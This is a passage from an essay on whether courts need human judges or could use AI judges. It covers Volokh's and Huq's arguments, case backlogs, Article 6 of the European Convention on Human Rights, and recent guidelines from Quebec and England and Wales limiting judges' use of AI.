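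Very few cases change the law, however, so a critic could accept everything Vos says here and still give AI nearly all trials, leaving a small number of human judges at the top. But nobody knows in advance which cases will change the law. In 1932 the House of Lords used a claim about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer to establish that manufacturers owe a duty of care to the people who consume their products. A system that sorted cases by subject might well have grouped that claim with Briggs's kettle example.

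Human judges can develop the law only if ordinary disputes can reach them. They also need experience, which senior judges have usually gained through years in practice or on lower courts. If AI decided all the routine cases, the next generation would have fewer places to learn.

### The case for accepting an AI judge

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) proposes assessing AI judges by the opinions they write. He names his test after John Henry, the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. An AI and a group of capable humans write opinions on the same cases, and expert evaluators grade them without knowing who wrote which. If the AI's opinions are at least as persuasive as the average human's, Volokh thinks people should accept it as a judge.

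Volokh argues that people can't see inside a human judge's head and trust judges largely because of the quality of the judges' written reasons, so they have no good ground to demand more from a machine. He applies the same test to compassion and to new legal rules. If an AI's treatment of a sad case persuades evaluators that it has weighed the human side properly, he doesn't think it matters that the AI feels nothing.

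The test has a weakness if the AI can argue persuasively for either outcome, as Vos says it can. Evaluators who see only one opinion may be measuring how well it is written. They could guard against this by reading the best opinion for each side before choosing. Even a perfect score wouldn't satisfy those who think litigants are owed an author who is their equal or who is responsible for the decision, but Volokh can fairly ask them what a litigant loses if the outcome and the reasons are just as good. Some litigants would feel the loss strongly and others wouldn't notice it, which is a reason to let people choose a human judge rather than ban AI judges for everyone.

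In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, another American law professor, considers four possible foundations for a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the state's duty to give reasoned and individual treatment, and harm to others. He concludes that none of them justifies such a right. He argues that people should instead be able to enforce a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. A risk tool is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 in every 100 people whom it gives a 20% chance of reoffending do reoffend.

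Huq's proposed right works best for predictions. Nobody can calibrate a ruling on whether a landlord behaved reasonably, because no later event will reveal the right answer. The right would also need a court to hear complaints that a machine was badly calibrated. If that court were another machine, people could make the same complaint about it, so the proposal seems to require a human judge somewhere.

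The most urgent argument against insisting on human judges is that many people never reach one, and without a machine's decision they would realistically get none. Vos estimates that 15 million people in England and Wales have a civil dispute each year. Briggs's 2016 review found that people with small and medium claims had very poor access to justice, because lawyers cost too much relative to the sums involved and the loser might have to pay the other side's lawyers too.

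AI could make the shortage of judges worse, since anyone can now have a chatbot draft a claim in seconds. Briggs expects a "tsunami" of such claims. He thinks courts can't and shouldn't limit them with higher fees, citing the 2017 UNISON case, in which the UK Supreme Court struck down fees for employment tribunals. Claims to the tribunals had fallen by about two-thirds after the government introduced the fees.

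A right to a human judge is worth little to someone near the back of a long queue of cases. Brazil has a backlog of about 80 million cases, and Briggs cites a study that found its judges make an average of nine decisions per working day, or one about every 53 minutes in an eight-hour day. At that rate, even if every decision closed a case and nobody filed a new one, clearing the backlog would take roughly 40,000 judges a full year of 220 working days.

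Supporters of human judges can rightly reply that courts are short of judges because governments choose not to pay for more, but Briggs doubts that taxpayers will choose differently. The civil courts in England and Wales used to make a surplus of about £100 million a year, but the pandemic wiped it out, and any new money will probably go first to the backlog in the criminal courts. A better reply is that the state could offer machine decisions to people who want them and keep human judges for those who don't. But the two sides in a dispute may disagree about which they want, and a debtor who gains from delay would always ask for the judge.

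### What Article 6 requires

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people a right to a fair and public hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It applies to criminal charges and to disputes about civil rights and obligations. The Convention dates from 1950, and its drafters assumed that the tribunal would be human. The European Court of Human Rights has not yet ruled on an AI judge.

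In his 2025 speech, Vos concluded that an AI probably can't be an independent and impartial tribunal, though he could see both sides. He argued that a machine's training dictates its answers, but admitted that upbringing and education shape human judges too. He ultimately relied on machines having no emotions and being unable to actually show mercy. That is a doubtful reading of "independent and impartial", because impartiality often requires judges to put their feelings aside. The words "established by law" don't exclude a machine either, if a legislature sets one up by statute. A court could still decide that a fair hearing requires a human judge, but the wording doesn't require that conclusion.

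In the 2026 article *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human"), Farooqui argues that Article 6 already implies a human judge and that a new protocol to the Convention should make this explicit. In support, Farooqui cites the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, which called in 2021 for a right to a human judge at every stage of proceedings, and a UN expert on judicial independence, who wrote that the right to an independent tribunal "requires access to a human judge".

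However, Farooqui overstates the EU's AI Act by describing it as a ban on fully automated court decisions. The passage reserving final decisions for humans is a recital, so it isn't binding.

Older Article 6 rulings help show where a human judge would be needed if an AI didn't count as a tribunal. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights allowed officials to punish minor traffic offences as long as the driver could then take the case to a proper tribunal. In *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), it held that the chance to appeal did not excuse an ordinary criminal court's lack of impartiality. By analogy, a traffic authority or benefits office could let AI decide first if a human court could fully review the result, but a criminal court would need a human judge from the start.

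### At first instance, on appeal or somewhere

The premises also point to different places for the human.

| Where a human decides | Premises that support it | What AI could still do |
|---|---|---|
| At first instance, in every case | The judge could stand in the litigant's place; a person answers for the decision | Correct text and help with wording |
| On appeal, for anyone who asks | A final decision is the last chance; humans develop the law | Make the first decision |
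| Somewhere in the system | Someone must hear complaints about the machine itself | Make final decisions in individual cases |

Farooqui's six-part proposal tries to combine the first two versions. A human judge must make or confirm every final decision, and the parties must learn how AI contributed. They can have the case re-examined by a judge who had no part in the original decision. The law must authorise the use of AI and make a named judge accountable. Developers must test the system for accuracy and bias, and AI must have a smaller role when the stakes are higher.

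The first and last elements conflict. Farooqui would forbid AI to issue a judgment on its own, but would perhaps accept automated preliminary decisions in small claims if human review were available on request. If nobody requests a review, the preliminary decision becomes the only decision. England already has a similar arrangement for a narrow question. When a defendant in an online money claim admits the debt but asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and a dissatisfied party can ask a judge to reconsider. Meliniotis mentions this as a sign of how far automation has come, but people probably need a judge least when the debt is admitted and only the instalments have to be calculated.

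Farooqui also says that if AI reasoned as well as humans, human review would be largely a "symbolic formality", but an inexpensive one that preserved public trust. It would be inexpensive only if judges spent little time on it, and people might trust it less once they knew that. A tenant disputing an eviction would gain more from a full human hearing on request than from a judge's routine approval of the AI's draft.

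A right to appeal protects only the people who use it. Where someone could lose their home or their liberty, a legislature could send the case to a human without requiring an appeal, unless the person chose an automated decision after receiving independent advice.

### Where judges have drawn the line

Judges in Quebec and in England and Wales have recently set limits on their own use of AI. Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts adopted common guidelines, which became public in early September 2026. The guidelines apply particularly where a court has no authorised, secure AI tool of its own, according to the Court of Québec's announcement, *Judges’ Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

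The guidelines make judging the exclusive responsibility of judges. As Lee describes them, judges may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to do administrative work, and to find information within a specified set of sources. They may not use it for legal reasoning, to analyse facts or assess evidence, to decide the outcome, or to draft the reasons. Meliniotis proposes a similar line. The ban on drafting reasons applies even after a judge has decided the case, so it does more than protect the decision itself.

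The limits may loosen once the courts have tools they trust. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a pilot in which 22 volunteer judges, about 11% of the court's bench, tried AI agents between December 2025 and March 2026. The court's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* rules out using the pilot to automate legal reasoning or replace judges.

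On 9 October, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which commits it to adopting AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges there have nevertheless tested AI for summarising material, building chronologies and analysing documents. Meliniotis would object at least to the summaries, because whoever summarises a case chooses which facts the judge notices first.

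Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the statement also requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Sir Colin Birss, the judge who issued it, was due to succeed Vos as head of civil justice in November. Vos had warned in 2025 that checking an AI's advice in every case would probably be very expensive and slow, and might become impossible as machines improved.

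Judges made both sets of rules, and a legislature could replace them. The Quebec guidelines don't require judges to disclose that they used AI, so a litigant may never learn whether a judge followed them. Brazil's judges can also choose whether to mention AI use in their decisions, but a 2025 resolution requires the court's internal system to record it automatically.
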